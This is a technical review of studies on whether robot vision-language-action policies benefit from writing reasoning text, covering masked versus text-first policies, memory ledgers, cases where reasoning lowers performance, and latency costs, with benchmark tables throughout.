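The first policy chooses movements from p(a | c, r) and the second from p(a | c), where c is the context and r is the reasoning text. The two are otherwise identical, so comparing them isolates the effect of using the text as an input. Comparing the second with the third isolates the effect of using the text as a training target, except on memory tasks. The masked policy also avoids the disadvantage of a model whose reasoning is switched off, because its action expert never had access to the text and so couldn't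 come to depend on it.

The results, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark | No reasoning | Text-first | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, standard | 98.5 | 98.1 | 98.6 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.6 | 73.5 | 72.9 |
| Driving, scene score | 46.4 | 52.3 | 52.5 |
| RoboMME, counting tasks | 79.0 | 86.7 | 89.5 |
| RMBench, four tasks | 60.4 | 77.0 | 77.5 |

RoboMME and RMBench test memory. On LIBERO-Plus and the driving benchmark, the masked policy writes nothing before it acts. It still gets 5.3 of the 5.9 points that text-first reasoning added on LIBERO-Plus, and slightly more than the whole gain on the driving benchmark. There was nothing to gain on the standard LIBERO tasks.

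The baseline scored 67.6% on LIBERO-Plus. Lu and colleagues compare it with two published models that learned from the same LIBERO demonstrations without reasoning text, which scored 68.8% and 69.0%. The gain therefore doesn't come from an unusually weak baseline.

The uncertainty is larger than the paper's error bars. Those come from evaluating the same trained policy three times with different random seeds, so they don't measure how much the score would change if the team trained the policy again. The RoboMME experiments give a rough idea of that variation, because the team tried three weights for the text-prediction loss. On the counting tasks, text-first policies scored 86.7%, 84.7% and 73.0%, and masked policies scored 85.5%, 89.5% and 82.5%. A change in training settings can easily produce a difference of a point or two between text-first and masked policies. The masked policy did beat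 the no-reasoning policy at all three weights, and did so again when the team trained on all 16 RoboMME tasks.

The near-tie on LIBERO-Plus also hides two large differences that cancel out:

| Change to the scene | No reasoning | Text-first | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 41.0 | 51.5 | 42.2 |
| Sensor noise | 51.7 | 51.1 | 60.0 |
| Robot's starting pose | 59.7 | 71.1 | 69.9 |
| All seven kinds | 67.6 | 73.5 | 72.9 |

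When the camera moved, the text-first policy gained about 10 points and the masked policy gained almost nothing. With noisy images it was the other way round. With about 1,600 cases of each kind, a 9-point difference is far too large to be chance in the evaluation, although a second training run might shrink it. Perhaps writing down where things are helps when the view is unfamiliar but clear, whereas noise leads the model to write something false, which the text-first action expert then uses, but nobody has tested this. The two policies have not become interchangeable, so a developer has a reason to keep the text if the robot will meet new camera positions, but to drop it if the robot has cheap cameras that produce noisy images.

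The driving results are similarly mixed. Each policy drove 441 simulated scenes three times. The masked policy matched text-first on the overall scene score and passed about as many scenes (55.8% against 56.4%). But it caused an at-fault collision in 6.7% of runs, compared with 5.5% for text-first and 6.9% for the policy with no reasoning. It also drove 0.87 km per infraction, the same as the no-reasoning policy, while text-first drove 1.01 km. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they are worth checking with more runs because collisions are what an operator would most want the reasoning to prevent.

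Masking also limits how people can use the text. If the action expert has no access to the words, correcting them doesn't change the current movement, and an overseer who reads them learns what the backbone predicts but not what the action expert used. Lu and colleagues note that TacitVLA could still write its reasoning while the robot moves so that people can inspect it, but they leave this to future work. Such text would come after the choice of action, as in the action-first order.

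### When the robot needs notes

In RMBench's Press Button task, two numbers lie on the table. The robot has to press the left button as many times as the first number, the middle button as many times as the second, and then the right button once to confirm. After three presses the scene looks much as it did after two, so the robot can't tell from the current images how many presses are left.

In each call to a reasoning policy, the backbone writes the current subtask, and the system adds it to a ledger that every later call can read. The text-first policy writes the new entry before the robot moves and uses it immediately. The masked policy starts the movement using the existing ledger and writes the new entry while the robot moves.

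On Press Button, the no-reasoning policy, which has no ledger, succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the text-first policy and 74.3% for the masked policy. On the other three RMBench tasks, all three policies scored within about a point of one another, so Press Button accounts for almost all of the 17-point gain in the benchmark average.

The no-reasoning policy lacked both the ledger and the training on subtask text, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. But it is hard to see how a better representation of the current image could reveal a count that the image doesn't contain, so the ledger must account for most of the gain. The other two policies tied, which shows that the robot needs the note for later calls and not for the movement it makes while writing it. The robot can therefore keep moving while it writes.

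Earlier camera frames can also serve as memory. On RoboMME, all three policies could consult up to 32 of them, and the no-reasoning policy scored 79% on the counting tasks. The reasoning policies scored 8 to 10 points higher, a far smaller gap than on Press Button. The tasks differ, so this is only suggestive, but written notes probably help a robot less when it has a decent visual record.

A correct ledger doesn't guarantee a correct physical count, either. On Press Button, the ledger matched the instructed count in 99.7% of episodes, yet about a quarter of episodes failed. In every failure of the masked policy, the ledger looked right but the number of physical presses was wrong. Each entry names the subtask the robot is attempting but doesn't record whether it succeeded, so monitoring the robot through the ledger alone would have missed these failures.

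### Training on the meaning of the text

If the training signal is what matters, a model might not have to learn to write the reasoning in the first place. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Without Inference Cost*, tried an approach where the policy never produces a word. They recorded 500 demonstrations of a person adjusting a bottle and had Gemini explain the physical causes behind each of four phases: approach, grip, rotate and withdraw. A separate, frozen language model turned each explanation into a vector. During training, a small extra module g translated the policy's internal vector for each piece of movement, z, into the same space, and the training rewarded it for pointing in the same direction as the explanation's vector e:

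loss = movement loss + 0.1 · (1 − cos(g(z), e))

The team then discarded the extra module, trained the policy on robot data, and ran it 100 times in the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator. These are the success rates on the bottle task:

| Use of the reasoning in training | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| No bottle demonstrations, no reasoning | 70 |
| Bottle demonstrations, no reasoning | 79 |
| Reasoning text as an extra input | 71 |
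| Predicting the text word by word | 74 |
| Matching the plain instruction instead | 58 |
| Matching one vector for the whole episode | 85 |
| Matching one vector per phase | 90 |

Matching the explanation of each phase raised success by 11 points over the same demonstrations without reasoning. The content of the text evidently mattered, because matching the plain instruction did worse than matching no text. The phase-by-phase version also did better on two tasks that were not in the bottle demonstrations, shaking a bottle (54% to 45%) and moving a can to a pot (26% to 20%). With 100 attempts each, neither lead is convincing alone. Matching a single vector for the whole episode didn't help on the new tasks, which suggests that the reasoning has to line up with the movements it explains.

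One result seems to conflict with TacitVLA's. A policy trained to predict the reasoning word by word scored 74%, 5 points lower than one trained on the demonstrations without reasoning. That difference is within the noise, but there was no sign of a gain. The reason may be the architecture. TacitVLA's backbone is a VLM that can already generate text, whereas the policy here is a 2-billion-parameter network for generating movements, with a frozen language encoder attached. Training it to predict words may use up capacity without shaping the internal representations it uses to generate movements.

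These results come from one simulator and demonstrations of a single task. Li and colleagues also didn't test a policy that writes its own reasoning before acting. Their experiment therefore shows that a policy can benefit from reasoning it never writes, but not whether writing it would have helped more.

### Evidence that writing still adds something

Two other 2026 papers find that writing text at deployment gives a benefit that training on it didn't replace. *R³* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model whose reasoning steers a low-level policy. The comparison models learned from reasoning text through pre-training or co-training, but gave instructions without writing any reasoning. The model that reasoned at deployment generalised better beyond its training data. The paper presents this as evidence against the view that reasoning text is mainly useful as a training signal.

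Writing the reasoning may help, but *R³*'s comparison changes two things at once. The models that didn't reason learned by imitating examples, while *R³*'s own model was trained with reinforcement learning. Reasoning refined by trial and error could be much more useful than text copied from automatically generated labels, which most of the other studies used. If so, the quality of the text partly explains why TacitVLA's text-first and masked policies tied, since a model can't gain much from reading a description of a scene it already represents well.

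*SeeQ* (2026) tests a related case, a value function that estimates how well the task is going. These estimates steer an existing policy, which chooses the movements. On a shirt-hanging task, the policy succeeded in 10 of 24 trials by itself and in 8 with a value function that had no subtask training. Training the value function to predict the current subtask raised this to 15. Having it write the subtask and use that text as an input raised the number of successes to 22.

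So learning to predict the subtask and then reading it each added seven successes, unlike the TacitVLA pattern. The models' different outputs could explain this. *SeeQ*'s value estimate resets when one subtask ends and the next begins, so the correct estimate depends directly on which subtask is under way. A grasping movement often doesn't depend on the subtask, because the hand closes around the shirt in the same way whatever the step is called. The text should be most useful as an input when the correct output depends on the subtask and the images alone don't show which subtask is under way.

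### What nobody has tested

Nobody has yet published a comparison of policies that differ only in the mask on a real robot in an unfamiliar home. π0.5 was tested in unfamiliar rooms, but its version without written subtasks was a model with a part switched off. The TacitVLA team compared matched policies, but only in simulation and on recorded driving. The benchmark tasks resembled the demonstrations, and the ECoT-Lite team also found that text at deployment added nothing under those conditions.

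The models are also small. TacitVLA's have between 2.5 and 3.9 billion parameters, and the component sizes that Black and colleagues give for π0.5 add up to about 3.3 billion. A much larger model could change the result in either direction. Its backbone may already represent most of what reasoning labels would teach it, which would shrink the gain from training on them. But it would also write better plans, which could make the text more useful as an input.

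The kind of text matters too. TacitVLA's reasoning on LIBERO was a few sentences describing the scene and the plan, and its ledger entries were single subtasks without image coordinates. The full reasoning model that kept its lead on the real WidowX arm wrote bounding boxes and gripper positions. That kind of text seemed to help most, but the masked design has not yet been tested with it on the unfamiliar objects where it helped. Training two copies of a π0.5-style model to predict such text, letting only one use it, and comparing them in kitchens neither had seen would settle much of the question.

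## When does reasoning first make performance worse?

Writing reasoning text before acting has lowered performance in several studies, by about 1 point in a self-driving model and by 24 points in a simulated robot following directions through a building. The largest loss occurred when the model wrote long texts and made many decisions in a row. Lin and colleagues argue that reasoning text helps weak models and hurts strong ones, but their evidence is weaker than it first appears.

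### One driving model at three stages of training

The Li Auto team trained a model with a 7-billion-parameter language backbone on two driving tasks. In the navigation task, the model uses the signs in view to pick a direction in an underground garage, for example to find the exit or the lift. In the path task, set on an open road, the model outputs five points leading towards a target such as a parked silver SUV. The text-first version describes the scene, works out what it implies and states a decision before giving its answer.

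They started from the same model at three stages of its training. The earliest version had only learned to connect its image encoder to its language model. The middle version had also learned from public datasets, several of them about driving, and the latest from annotated images of the signs and markings that matter for parking. The team then trained each version on the two tasks, with and without reasoning text:

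| Starting point | Navigation F1, no text | Navigation F1, text-first | Path error, no text | Path error, text-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 63.73 | 68.89 | 2.23 m | 1.95 m |
| Middle | 70.40 | 69.13 | 1.75 m | 1.87 m |
| Latest | 73.49 | 72.14 | 1.82 m | 1.83 m |

F1 is a score out of 100 that penalises both wrong directions and missed ones. Path error is the average distance between the model's points and the correct ones.

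Text helped the earliest version on both tasks but hurt the two later versions. Lin and colleagues conclude that text helps a model until it can interpret the scene, then interferes.

The losses are small. The navigation test has about 5,000 questions, so 1.35 points is roughly 70 decisions, or about one and a half standard errors if the two versions made their mistakes independently. Finding a similar loss at two stages makes the harm more believable, but changing the training settings changed the scores of Lu and colleagues' policies by more than this. The middle version's extra 12 cm of path error, measured on about 16,000 examples, is better evidence of harm. The latest version's extra centimetre is within the standard deviation the paper reports for this measure.

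A later version isn't always stronger. Without text, the middle version drew more accurate paths than the latest, and it also lost more accuracy when the team added text. This still fits the claim if "strong" means good at the task. But the evidence comes from three versions of one model, all the same size, so it can't show what happens in larger models.

The later stages also trained the model to recognise the signs and markings that the reasoning text describes, which may have made the text redundant. A much larger model that had not been trained on parking signs might still benefit from the reasoning text.

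The earliest version's 5-point gain is also ambiguous. Training on the text could have taught the model which signs matter, even if writing the text before each decision added nothing. An action-first version at that stage would help separate the two effects, but the team reports action-first results only for the latest stage.

Other researchers can't easily check the reversal because Li Auto owns the driving data. Lin and colleagues call the reversal their least portable result, since public benchmarks rarely come with a matched series of checkpoints. They also list the short tasks as a limitation, because each question asks for only one decision or one short path, and reasoning text has helped most on long tasks.

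*DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides a counterexample among robot models, a strong model that evidently still gained from reasoning text. The paper compares two versions of the model with the same action decoder and the same reinforcement learning, one trained with reasoning text and one without. The version without text succeeded on 93.8% of LIBERO attempts, and the version with text on 97.0%. With 50 attempts at each task, a 3.2-point gap is very unlikely to be chance.

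### Moving the text after the action

If writing text before acting hurts performance, a model should do better when it acts first and explains afterwards. The latest version of Li Auto's model scored 74.50 on navigation when it acted first, compared with 72.14 when it wrote text first and 73.49 when it wrote no text. Its path error when acting first was 1.80 m, only 2 or 3 cm lower than in the other two settings.

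The action-first model also had different training, which could account for some of the gain. So Lin and colleagues trained a hybrid on an even mix of both orders and used the prompt to choose between them. With the same weights, it scored 74.04 action-first and 71.71 text-first. This is good evidence that putting the text before the decision lowers this model's score by about 2 points.

They also changed the order without retraining, by editing the prompts of two general video models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Video-R1. Answering first raised the score in all six comparisons, by 1.1 to 4.1 points. Video-R1 gained even though its developers had used reinforcement learning to improve its step-by-step reasoning. But these models answer questions about videos and don't control anything. A more relevant test would be to run the text-first driving model in the action-first order without retraining. The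 team describes doing this but reports no score.

The robot-arm experiment is weaker evidence that reasoning first hurts. The team trained OpenVLA on LIBERO-90 with the reasoning data from *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*. The model succeeded on 67.1% of attempts when it generated text before the action and 69.2% when it generated text afterward, compared with 62.0% for OpenVLA without text. Text before the action therefore seems to have helped, but slightly less than text after it.

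Even that ranking is uncertain. Ten attempts at each of 90 tasks give a standard error of about 1.5 points per score, so the 2.1-point lead for action-first could easily be due to chance. The 62.0% comes from another group's published results rather than a matched run. The team also excluded attempts in which the robot never moved, which an operator would count as failures. These are also not strong models. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, a much smaller text-first model succeeded about 90% of the time on the standard LIBERO-90 tasks.

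### Long routes through buildings

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aux-Think*, found a far larger loss. Their 8-billion-parameter model steers a simulated robot through realistic buildings that it hasn't seen before, following written directions. At each step it receives the current view and eight earlier frames. It then moves forward by 25, 50 or 75 cm, turns by 15, 30 or 45 degrees, or stops. All four versions learned from the same set of routes:

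| Version | Routes completed (%) |
|---|---|
| No reasoning text | 35.1 |
| Text-first | 11.4 |
| Action-first | 29.0 |
| Trained on reasoning text but writes none | 41.3 |

The last version's result fits the earlier evidence that a model can learn from reasoning text without writing it. But when the model had to write reasoning text before each move, it completed only a third as many routes as the version with no text.

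Wang and colleagues blame the training examples, which all come from correct routes. A robot that takes a wrong turn sees views it has never learned to describe. It generates a false statement, acts on it and goes further off course. In one example, the text-first model generated "we have not crossed the room" and drove 75 cm forward when it should have turned right. Success fell sharply as routes got longer, and both versions that generated text completed almost none of the routes over 70 steps.

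A small loss per decision can therefore become a large one over a whole task. Suppose that writing text adds a 1% chance at each step of a mistake the robot can't recover from. The chance of getting through 70 steps without one is

0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49

so the text would halve the success rate. Robots do recover from many mistakes, so this overstates the usual effect, but it shows why a one-point loss on Li Auto's single decisions could matter more in continuous driving.

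Action-first did 6 points worse than no text here, which conflicts with Li Auto's result, where it did better than no text. Since the explanation can't affect the action it follows, the harm must have come from training. The length of the text may be one cause. Most of the reasoning texts run to 200 or 300 words, while an action takes only a few, so learning to predict the text could crowd out learning to act. When Wang and colleagues cut the weight of the text in training to a tenth, success rose to 15.9% for text-first and 30.8% for action-first. At a hundredth, it fell back to 12.2% and 29.3%. If changing the weight is a good test of crowding out, it can explain only a small part of the loss.

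The version that gained from reasoning learned to write text and choose actions as separate tasks, each with its own prompt. Putting the text after the action is evidently not enough to make reasoning data useful.

### Precise movements

Text may also help with deciding what to do while making it harder to do it precisely. Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, tested general VLMs in simulated homes. The models had no special robot training and gave commands such as "rotate right 15 degrees". The researchers turned thinking on and off in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 on four kinds of task:

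- Perception: list the visible objects, where they are and what they are on or in.
- Planning: choose the steps of a household task, with ready-made functions for moving around.
- Alignment: turn the camera until a nearby object is in the centre of the view.
- Navigation: get within a metre of an object that is visible across the room.

With thinking on, overall performance on perception and planning rose, but success on alignment and navigation fell. Peng and colleagues suggest this may be because too much reasoning complicates simple actions, but they did not test that explanation.

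Alignment depends on an exact angle. In these 640-pixel-wide images with a 90-degree field of view, an object 100 pixels to the right of centre needs a turn of about 17 degrees. If the model first writes that the mug is "slightly to the right", that description doesn't help it choose between 10 degrees and 25. But a model that reasons can still align well. Of the 15 models in the study's main comparison, o3, which OpenAI built to reason before answering, scored highest on both alignment (64%) and navigation (63%). It differs from the others in many ways, so these scores don't show that reasoning helped it.

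The two models in the thinking test date from 2025, and neither has an action expert trained on robot movements. Their results are a reason to test precise movements separately in a VLA, but they don't show that a VLA would lose precision too.

In *ChatVLA-2*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) varied which layers of the action expert, the part of the model that generates movement, receive the model's reasoning. Their robot reads a handwritten equation on a whiteboard and picks the card with the answer. The model writes its reasoning, and a small module feeds a representation of it into the action expert. With equations that were not in the training data, the robot succeeded in 43 of 52 trials when the reasoning entered only the later half of the layers, 36 when it entered every layer, and 22 when it entered only the earlier half.

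Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning in the early layers makes movements unstable. They suggest it may replace a signal from the robot's observations that those layers need. Their own results make this doubtful, because the robot still succeeded in 36 trials when every layer received the reasoning, including the early ones, and the drop from 43 could be chance. The bigger problem for the early-only version may be that its later layers never received the reasoning.

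This task also required reasoning, since the robot had to work out the answer to know which card to take. The best of the other models in the study succeeded in only 10 of the 52 trials. The experiment compares better and worse ways of using reasoning, but doesn't test the same model without it.

### What causes the harm?

The simplest explanation is that the model writes something false and then acts on it. Direct evidence shows that false text can cause bad actions. Navigation collapsed when Lin and colleagues replaced the driving model's text with text that reached the wrong conclusion. When Yin and colleagues gave their robot model random reasoning text, its success on LIBERO fell from 96.8% to 85.1%. Most of the loss was on the suite that tests different goals, where success fell from 96.8% to 60.2%.

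Because the researchers deliberately corrupted the text in these tests, the results don't show how often a model makes such errors by itself, or whether those errors account for the losses in ordinary use. To find out, researchers would have to mark each text as true or false and check whether failures are more common when the text is false. The best hint so far is that Lu and colleagues' text-first policy did 9 points worse than their masked policy on noisy images, where false descriptions seem most likely.

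Attention may also explain why reasoning first can hurt performance. When a network chooses an action, attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier token. In the Li Auto navigation task, the text-first model put 18% of its attention on the image, 35% on the prompt and 47% on tokens it had already generated. The action-first model put 30% on the image, 47% on the prompt and 23% on generated tokens. Lin and colleagues argue that generating text first makes the decision depend less on the image.

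Much of this shift occurs because the three shares must add up to 100%, and the reasoning text adds about 130 tokens, which tends to shrink the other shares. Without the generated tokens, the image gets 34% of the remaining attention in the text-first model and 39% in the action-first model, a much smaller gap. The image's share also fell on the path task, from 25% to 17%, but the average path error differed by only 3 cm.

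When the team also replaced the image with a black frame, the log-probability of the correct direction fell by 0.25 in the text-first model and by 1.27 in the action-first model, so the text-first decision depended less directly on the image. But that would also happen if the text were working well, because a sentence such as "the exit sign points right" already contains what the model needs from the image. There is direct evidence that attention moved towards the text, but none that this made the decisions worse. Lin and colleagues caution that attention weights show which inputs a model attends to, not necessarily what information it uses.

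Yin and colleagues propose instead that reasoning hurts some models because they generate movements the same way they generate words. They started from π0-FAST, a model that outputs movements as tokens one after another. Adding reasoning text to that sequence lowered its success rate on LIBERO from 85.5% to 81.3%. They then built a decoder that still writes text token by token but outputs all the numbers in an action chunk at once. With this decoder, the model scored 92.7% without reasoning text and 96.8% with it.

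Text lowered the score by about 4 points in one design and raised it by about 4 in the other. This is direct evidence that the harm depends on the architecture, though the two designs also encode movements differently. Hiding the text from the new model at deployment barely changed its score (96.5%), which suggests that most of the gain came from training on the text. Models with a separate action expert don't generate movements word by word, so they should avoid this particular problem.

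The evidence is clearest for poor reasoning labels, because the Li Auto team changed the labels but kept the text-first order. For the original labels, they had asked a multimodal model to describe each scene and reason freely. These labels averaged 4.2 irrelevant details, and 85% included generic safety advice, such as a reminder to keep monitoring the road. For the improved labels, they used rules to derive the decision from the positions of the relevant signs, and the multimodal model only put that reasoning into prose. The new labels were about 40% shorter, averaged 0.3 irrelevant details, and contained no generic advice.

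With the improved labels, the latest text-first model's navigation score rose from 72.14 to 73.85, slightly above the 73.49 it scored with no text. Its path error fell from 1.83 m to 1.74 m. The team measured the length and relevance of the labels but not how often they contained the right decision, so the rules may have helped by making the labels more accurate as well as more concise.

Poor labels could also explain part of the loss in *Aux-Think*. Wang and colleagues had a large VLM write the labels after telling it the correct action, and their prompt encouraged expressions like "wait" and "Hmm". They did not try shorter texts.

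The results with improved labels weaken the claim that strong models do better without text before the action, since the same model that got worse with the original text got slightly better with the improved text. Lin and colleagues reply that flawless reasoning labels are expensive and hard to produce at scale, and they still recommend acting first. But on the path task, improved text before the action gave a lower error than the original text after it (1.74 m against 1.80 m), and they report no action-first result with the improved text. A developer whose model loses a point or two from reasoning first should try improving the labels before removing the text.

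## What does reasoning first cost in time and computing?

On a fast data-centre GPU, writing one subtask before acting adds about a tenth of a second to a model call, and writing a few sentences adds about a third of a second. An older design wrote hundreds of tokens for every step of the arm, which took several seconds. The delay matters little if the next action chunk is ready before the robot finishes the current one. Otherwise the robot has to pause or act on old images. The methods that cut the delay most let the text go out of date, replace it with vectors that nobody can read, or don't write it at all.

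### Adding up one call

Lu and colleagues divide a call into stages. T_action is the time for encoding the images, processing the prompt and generating the movements, which every policy has to do. T_reason is the time for generating the text, plus a few milliseconds in which the backbone processes it for the action expert. T_exec is the execution window, the time the robot takes to carry out one chunk before the next is due. For a text-first policy,

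latency = T_action + T_reason

If the model chooses the movement first and writes the text while the robot moves, the text only causes a delay when it takes longer than the movement:

latency = T_action + max(0, T_reason − T_exec)

Lu and colleagues timed their policies on one H100, a data-centre GPU. The times are in milliseconds, and small differences between the policies mean that some rows don't add up exactly:

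| Benchmark | Text | Execution window | Latency without text | Time for the text | Text-first latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Scene description and plan | 250 | 147 | 345 | 495 |
| RoboMME, counting tasks | Next subtask | 800 | 127 | 93 | 220 |
| RMBench, Press Button | Next subtask | 6,972 | 170 | 66 | 236 |
| Driving | Chain of causation | 100 | 127 | 143 | 269 |

On LIBERO, the model predicts ten steps per call and the robot carries out five of them. Each step takes 50 ms, so the five take 250 ms. Suppose the robot takes new images as it starts one set of five steps, and the model computes the next set while the robot moves. Without text, the next set is ready after 147 ms, which is 103 ms before the robot needs it. If the model generates text first, the next set is ready after 495 ms, which is 245 ms too late.

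If the robot stops and waits during those 245 ms, it moves for only 250 of every 495 ms, and a motion that should take 10 seconds takes nearly 20. It can instead carry out the five predicted steps that it would normally discard, which last 250 ms and so cover the wait. But by the end of the tenth step, it is acting on images that are about a second old, compared with half a second without text. If someone moves the soup can during that second, the robot reaches for the can's old position.

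Success rates on LIBERO don't reflect the extra time or computing that reasoning takes, because the simulator advances only when it receives an action. A policy that generates text before acting may match the success rate of one that acts directly on LIBERO, but it would be slower or less responsive on a real arm.

RoboMME is much more forgiving. The robot carries out 16 steps per call, which gives a window of 800 ms, and the text is a single subtask. If the model writes it during the movement, the latency is

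127 + max(0, 93 − 800) = 127 ms

The slowest subtask took 180 ms, far less than the window. Even the text-first policy is ready after 220 ms, so a robot that computes while it moves would never have to pause for the text. By the same formula, LIBERO's longer text would overrun the movement by 95 ms and raise the latency to 242 ms.

The driving policy takes longer than its 100 ms window even when it generates no text. Each call predicts the next 6.4 seconds of driving, so the car still has a path to follow, but it responds later to anything new. At 50 km/h, the car travels about two metres during the 143 ms spent on text.

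Writing the text during the movement removes the wait but not the computation. On RoboMME, the GPU works for about 220 ms per call whether the model writes the text before the movement or during it. Text written during the movement also comes too late for anyone to block that movement.

### Where the tenfold slowdown comes from

Lu and colleagues also cite a much larger slowdown. An embodied chain-of-thought model ran at 0.3 to 0.5 calls a second, while the same architecture without reasoning text ran at 3 to 4. At those speeds, a call takes two to three seconds with text and about 0.3 seconds without. The figures come from *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, which tested both models on an RTX 4090, a high-end desktop GPU, without compiling them into optimised code. On an H100, with compiled code and 8-bit numbers, the reasoning model reached 1 to 1.2 calls a second.

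The same team says its text-free models are about three times faster than full reasoning, but this compares the reasoning model on the H100 with text-free models on the desktop GPU. With both on the desktop GPU, the text-free models are 6 to 13 times faster. The team found that compiling hardly speeds up models that don't reason, so threefold is a reasonable estimate for a developer with an H100.

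Neither ratio is a good guide to newer models. In *Fast ECoT*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) timed embodied chain-of-thought at 5.0 seconds per call in LIBERO, also on an RTX 4090. Their 7-billion-parameter model writes a full chain of text for every step of movement, because each call generates only one step. The text-first version of TacitVLA takes 495 ms per call and produces five usable steps, or 99 ms per step. Using each text for five steps accounts for a factor of five in this fiftyfold difference. TacitVLA's faster GPU, smaller model and shorter text also contribute.

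### Does delay make robots fail?

Delay can lower success as well as slow the robot down. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained an arm to insert pegs, screw in a table leg and fit a drawer, using a policy that chooses a new movement ten times a second. On the real robot, the total delay was about 40 ms: 30 ms for the camera images to reach the computer, 5 ms to process them and 5 ms to run the network. The arm moved smoothly with this delay, but when the team artificially raised the inference latency to 60 ms, it jittered and its performance dropped substantially.

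The 40 ms and 60 ms figures may not be directly comparable. The 40 ms covers the whole path from camera to action, but the team calls the 60 ms "inference latency", which may exclude camera and processing delays. If so, the total rose to about 95 ms. The team gives no success rates for the slower setting, so the size of the drop in success is unknown.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to VLAs. The policy is a small image network trained in simulation, without exposure to varied inference delays. Its tasks require constant small corrections while objects are touching, so old images should do the most harm there. The same team found that predicting chunks of actions worked worse than predicting one action at a time, and suggests this is because the tasks need such quick reactions. If VLAs are equally sensitive to delay on these tasks, removing the reasoning text won't make them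 fast enough, since the policies that Lu and colleagues timed take at least 127 ms before generating any text.

Tabletop tasks with objects that stay put seem to tolerate far more delay. Duan and colleagues tested several faster versions of embodied chain-of-thought on household tasks with a real Franka arm, with 180 trials per version. They also ran 400 attempts per version on LIBERO:

| Version | LIBERO, time per step | LIBERO, success (%) | Real arm, time per step | Real arm, success (%) |
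|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 s | 70.3 | 5.6 s | 64.0 |
| High-level text updated every five steps | 3.5 s | 66.5 | 4.3 s | 47.8 |
| Lower numerical precision | 2.2 s | 75.3 | 2.4 s | 62.2 |
| Fast ECoT, waiting for the text | 2.2 s | 80.0 | 2.5 s | 63.3 |
| Fast ECoT, text in the background | 0.7 s | 77.5 | 0.7 s | 70.0 |

On the real arm, the fastest version's success rate was 6 points higher than the original's, with a standard error of about 5 points, so cutting the delay by a factor of almost eight made no clear difference to success. Over 40 steps, the original spends nearly four minutes computing and the fastest version spends about half a minute.

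The versions in the table differ in how they produce their text as well as in delay, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the delay. A better test would add fixed delays to one VLA and measure its success with both still and moving objects.

### Reusing earlier text

Fast ECoT saves time because much of the reasoning text repeats from one step to the next. In 1,110 recordings from the Bridge dataset, Duan and colleagues found that only 8.4% of the plan changed at each step. They split the reasoning into parts, such as the plan, the subtask, the next movement and the object positions, and have the model generate them all in parallel. Each part needs the parts before it as context, so the model uses the versions of those parts from the previous step.

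The parts differ in length, from under 20 tokens for the gripper to over 120 for the objects. If the GPU processed them as one fixed batch, it would waste computation padding the short parts to match the longest. A scheduler avoids this by starting new work as soon as a short part finishes. In the background version, the model generates the seven action tokens from the latest stored text and updates that text separately, so the robot doesn't wait for it.

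The method needs no new training, but the version that waits for the text is no faster than running the original model at lower numerical precision. Most of the speedup comes from letting the robot act before the text is finished. Even then, the time per step on the real arm averaged 716 ms with a standard deviation of 529 ms, so a developer would have to plan for some steps taking well over a second.

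On LIBERO, reusing text also raised success by about 10 points, which is more than three standard errors. Duan and colleagues suggest that carrying over earlier reasoning reduces inconsistencies between steps. Reusing text produced no such gain on the real arm when the arm waited for the text.

Old text can also hurt performance. The version that updated its high-level text every five steps did 16 points worse than the original on the real arm, a difference of about three standard errors. This is surprising given how little the plan changes. Perhaps the few words that do change are the ones that move the robot on to its next subtask. But the background version also uses old text and had the highest success rate on the real arm, so the text's age alone can't explain the loss.

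People can still read the text in Fast ECoT, but it lags behind the robot. A program that checks the stored text before each movement may approve a description of a scene that has since changed. The background version's actions also generally depended less on the text, which makes the text less useful for checking. The GPU still regenerates every part of the chain, including parts that rarely change, which Duan and colleagues list as a limitation.

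### Reasoning only when it is needed

A robot that reasons on a fraction f of its calls has an average latency of

T_action + f · T_reason

With the LIBERO timings, reasoning on one call in ten would lower the average call time to about 182 ms. Calls with reasoning would still take 495 ms, so the robot would need a safe way to pause, and the model would need a reliable way to detect when reasoning justifies the delay.

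*Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) describes OneTwoVLA as a single model that both reasons and acts, and learns when to switch between the two. It can reason again after a mistake and recover. Between bouts of reasoning, it keeps its latest text as memory. People can read this text, but it can become outdated if the model doesn't detect that something has changed. Developers also have to train the model on synthetic reasoning data made for this purpose.

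Izzo and colleagues instead add a separate router to an existing VLA. Before the robot moves, the router measures the distance between the backbone's representation of the first images and instruction and its representations of tasks the robot has completed. A small network then chooses between acting, thinking and abstaining. If it chooses thinking, the VLM describes the objects and subgoals, and the system adds this text to the instruction. The router then checks the task again and either starts it or abstains.

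The router delays the first movement by 523 ms if it selects direct action, and by 1.6 seconds if it selects reasoning first. It runs once per episode, and the robot then moves at its normal speed. In an episode of nearly two minutes, the longer delay adds about 1.5% to the total time.

On a real arm, the router cut the average episode from 171 seconds to 71, but mainly because the robot stopped attempting tasks it was likely to fail. On tasks with ambiguous instructions or objects it had never seen, the average fell from 207 seconds to 25. On familiar tasks, it fell only from 115 to 109. Six of the 40 refusals were unnecessary. The baseline never reasons, so the experiment doesn't measure how much time the router saves compared with reasoning on every call.

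The text is readable and finished before the robot starts moving, so a person or program can check it first. But it describes only the opening scene, and Izzo and colleagues acknowledge that the router can't respond if someone interferes halfway through the task.

### Slow reasoning and fast movements

The model can also reason less often than it moves. *LaST0* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA with a slow part that reasons and a fast part that controls movement. The slow part predicts four future moments in the task. For each, it produces one vector for the camera image, one for the 3D shape of the scene and one for the robot's state, so its reasoning is 12 vectors long instead of hundreds of words. At every step, the fast part chooses a movement using the latest images and the slow part's most recent vectors.

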